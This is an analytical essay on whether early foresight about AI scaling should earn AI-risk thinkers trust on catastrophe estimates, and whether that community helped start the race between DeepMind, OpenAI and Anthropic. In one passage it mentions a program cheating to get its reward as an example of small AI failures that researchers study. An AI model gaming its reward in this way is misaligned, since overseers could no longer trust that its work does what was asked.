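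### Judging pace and judging danger

A forecast of catastrophe combines a judgement about pace with a judgement about danger:

chance of catastrophe by a given date = chance that very powerful AI arrives by then × chance of catastrophe by then if it does

Suppose someone gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2050, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe would be 2 per cent. If the success of scaling persuaded this person to raise the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance would quadruple to 8 per cent, even though they had learned nothing about what powerful AI would do.

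The two figures are linked, which is the best argument for letting foresight about pace affect estimates of danger. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, which is what Legg feared in 2009. If that raises the second figure from 10 to 15 per cent, the total becomes 12 per cent. But this rise comes from the earlier date, no matter who predicted it, so anyone who accepts that date can make the same adjustment without trusting risk thinkers about anything else.

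Much of the disagreement is about the second figure, as it was in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters there underestimated AI's progress, and the people who expected faster progress have a fair claim to more trust about dates, but that does not settle who is right about the second figure.

People also learn to judge the pace of AI progress and its dangers in different ways. At Baidu, Amodei could add data or layers to a network, see whether the errors fell, and try again. Nobody has had that kind of practice at judging whether a machine far more capable than people would stay under control. Researchers can get some practice from smaller failures, such as a program cheating to get its reward, by checking whether they expected them. Those who study such failures may become better judges of larger ones, which would be a better reason to trust their judgement on risk than having foreseen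 scaling.

How much a good record on scaling should raise trust in someone's judgement of danger depends on how closely the two are related. If the correlation between them is r, someone whose record is z standard deviations above average can be expected to be r × z standard deviations above average at judging danger. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only as an example, someone whose record is two standard deviations above average would be expected to judge danger better than about 73 per cent of people. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be 58 per cent. Nobody has measured r. It is probably low for someone with one famous success, because one success may be mostly luck.

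If foresight about scaling makes someone's judgement on danger more trustworthy, it does so more for Amodei than for Yudkowsky, who warns that everyone will die if people build superhuman AI under present conditions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Salon quotes, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously at least as a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome bad enough to matter. Yudkowsky's supporters can object that knowing how to improve a network is little help in predicting what goals it will develop. They may be right, but the objection applies equally to Amodei, Sutskever and Legg, so anyone who accepts it can no longer use their foresight as evidence of danger.

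A record of foresight about scaling is a good reason to listen to someone on when powerful AI will arrive, but a weak reason to accept their estimate of the danger. It is an even weaker reason to accept the estimate of someone else who shares their worry.

### Credit for foresight and responsibility for the race

The founders who foresaw the importance of scaling also built the companies that are racing to develop AGI. Anyone who counts them as risk thinkers when crediting the risk community with that foresight also has to count them as risk thinkers when deciding who started the race. Founders such as Amodei would dispute that they deserve blame, because they think having careful companies at the front improves the outcome, but they are still responsible for their part in starting the race.

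Torres argues in Salon that no group has done more to accelerate the AI race than the people who warn about it. Much of the evidence is about funding. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has called AGI by far the biggest risk of this century, invested early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In 2010, Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and Kurzweil. Afterwards Hassabis followed Thiel home and asked for money, and Thiel provided $1.85 million.

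Sam Altman made the charge more personal on 3 February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman gave three reasons: Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

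The point about DeepMind is well supported. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile of Yudkowsky, reports that he introduced the company's founders to Thiel in 2010. On OpenAI, Altman is the best witness to his own motives, although his May 2015 email to Musk gave a more immediate motive, which was that someone other than Google should build AI first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces OpenAI's founding to the writings of "doomers", but it may be relying on Altman's account. Yudkowsky's influence did not require a personal relationship. In December 2022 he wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met.

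Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is much harder to believe. Yudkowsky did not build AlexNet or GPT-3, and he misjudged how capable networks like these would become. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics and the compliment implied that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for what he was criticising. Torres, who thinks the remark is broadly right, concedes that Altman was partly trolling.

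The belief rule can be applied to the companies' founders as well as the forecasters. Legg met it before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Altman met it in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His better-known remark from that year, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, is weaker evidence because its ending, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", makes it sound half like a joke. Salon leaves out that ending. Amodei had done years of safety work before he co-founded Anthropic.

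By this test, each of the three companies had at least one founder who was already worried. This result is clearer than the one for foresight, where risk thinkers were a majority only on a generous reading. Anyone who accepts the belief rule because it gives risk thinkers credit for Legg and Amodei must also accept that it gives them more responsibility than credit, since it also covers Altman, who is not on anyone's list of people who foresaw scaling.

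### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Responsibility depends on what would have happened without these people. Torres thinks there would probably have been no race. A commenter under *The AI people have been right a lot* thinks there is a good case that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. By early 2020 Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion, so models were growing at companies whose founders had no known ties to the risk community.

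It is hard to argue both that the race was inevitable and that the risk community deserves much credit for foresight. If many companies were about to train a model like GPT-3, the race would have come anyway, but then belief in scaling was common and the risk community deserves little credit for it. If hardly anyone else had the conviction to do so, as Gwern argued in 2020, then the few people who did brought the race forward, perhaps by several years, and bear more responsibility for it.

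Founders can accept this and still defend what they did. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that if the company announced a slowdown, some rivals would be delighted because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win. He argued that a company at the frontier can reduce the risk in ways an outsider can't. This argument does much less to justify starting a race than to justify a careful company staying in one that has already begun.

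Torres goes further and concludes that governments should not listen to people who helped cause the problem, comparing them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. This is a fair objection to putting them in charge but a poor reason to ignore their warnings, since they know better than most people where the risks are.

### One community or two

How much blame the risk community deserves depends on whether safety advocates and AI companies belong to the same community. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as two branches of one friendly movement. Exxon would work on fossil fuel "capabilities" and Greenpeace on fossil fuel "safety". Their members would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety already worked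 like this. He pointed out that people who cared about safety had started the best AI companies for safety reasons, and named Legg as an early example.

Alexander did not recommend a break with the AI companies. He feared that a campaign to shame them would mostly slow down those that responded to criticism, and he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he had made up. He also worried that hostility would make the safety movement lose access to new models and damage its reputation among AI researchers, from whom it recruits. He admitted, though, that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race against DeepMind.

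In the AI Impacts reply *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Jeffrey Heninger attributes the closeness between AI safety researchers and AI companies to a shared belief. Heninger thinks both groups want a technological utopia, see AGI as the best tool for reaching it, and disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give an AGI human values. Most environmentalists, by contrast, do not want a future that runs on oil. Heninger compares safety researchers to the minority of environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, and is not surprised that safety researchers sometimes go on to found AI companies.

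The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres propose the widest grouping, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's encyclopedia article *TESCREAL* summarises their 2024 paper as arguing that the race between DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others came out of these movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also traces the ideals behind AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and accuses AGI's builders of using the language of safety to escape accountability. One can reject this moral criticism of the builders' values and still accept the history of who founded what.

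Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone with links to more than one. Legg meets the looser definition because he spoke to transhumanists and accepted a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm, and Gwern meets it by his own account of his interests. Amodei probably does too, through effective altruism and his contact with MIRI, but Sutskever has no known links. Too little is known about what the four believed to say with confidence that any of them meets the stricter definition.

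More importantly, Torres's grouping includes people who aren't worried about AI, such as Kurzweil and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely and wants AI to go faster. If this wide group foresaw scaling, that isn't evidence that worry is justified. It does support the idea that belief in human-level AI came first and led some people to fear it, others to build it and others to welcome it. Heninger, a member of the AI risk community, reached much the same view as Torres, a critic of it, and their agreement is better evidence than either view would be alone.

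| Who counts as the risk community | Credit for foreseeing scaling | Responsibility for the race |
|---|---|---|
| Only people outside the AI companies | Gwern, Cannell and a few others on the forums | Yudkowsky's publicity and introductions; Tallinn's investments |
| Also company founders and staff who were worried at the time | Adds Legg, Amodei and, on a generous reading, Sutskever | Adds a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
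| Everyone in Gebru and Torres's grouping | Adds Kurzweil and perhaps other enthusiasts | Adds people who want AI to go faster |

Many safety advocates reject any grouping that includes the companies. In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that people who call themselves the AI safety community had split into two camps, one that wanted to race to superintelligence "safely" and one that wanted no race. An effective altruist who shared the post on the movement's forum thought that most of the movement's money, power and influence was on the racing side, and so hardly identified with effective altruism any more. A reader on LessWrong replied to Tegmark's post that people can argue against racing without sorting each other into camps, and that polarisation does a lot of harm.

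A commenter under *evalu's Shortform* takes a harsher view, dismissing people who work for AI companies or their funders, and even those who try to align language models, as a distraction or worse. The commenter thanks the early advocates and says that AI safety now belongs to the public.

Yudkowsky's own history partly supports the case for separation. A commenter under *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research, quotes him as saying "I did my crying in 2015" and takes this to mean that he lost hope after OpenAI was founded. If so, he regretted one of the results for which Altman later praised him. But the same commenter points out that MIRI had once planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI. In those years, MIRI disagreed with the companies more about who should build such a machine and how than about whether anyone should.

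Other members accept that the community is responsible. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* says the AI safety community created the AGI race, because all the leading companies in it began as safety companies. *What just happened?* holds alignment researchers to account for their part in the companies' work because they think harder about their effect on the world than any group of similar size. That standard is demanding, but it fits the claim about foresight, since people who ask for trust because they saw what was coming can't also say they didn't know what they were helping to build.

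The line between the camps has not become clearer since. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330, and Amodei signed too. A signature does not prove that someone fears a catastrophe, and many signatories were presumably also helping to build the next model. Sorting people by employer would put all of them on the companies' side, however worried they were.

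Separating the movement from the companies removes most of the movement's responsibility but also most of its credit, since only Gwern of the four men would remain. It is hard to assign Legg's forecast in December 2009 to the movement and his co-founding of DeepMind the next year to the industry, because his views hardly changed in between. He had already told Yudkowsky that what mattered was the safety of the first powerful AGI, whoever built it. Amodei's career can't be divided this way at all, because training GPT-3 was both his best-documented bet on scaling and, until he founded Anthropic, his largest contribution to the race.
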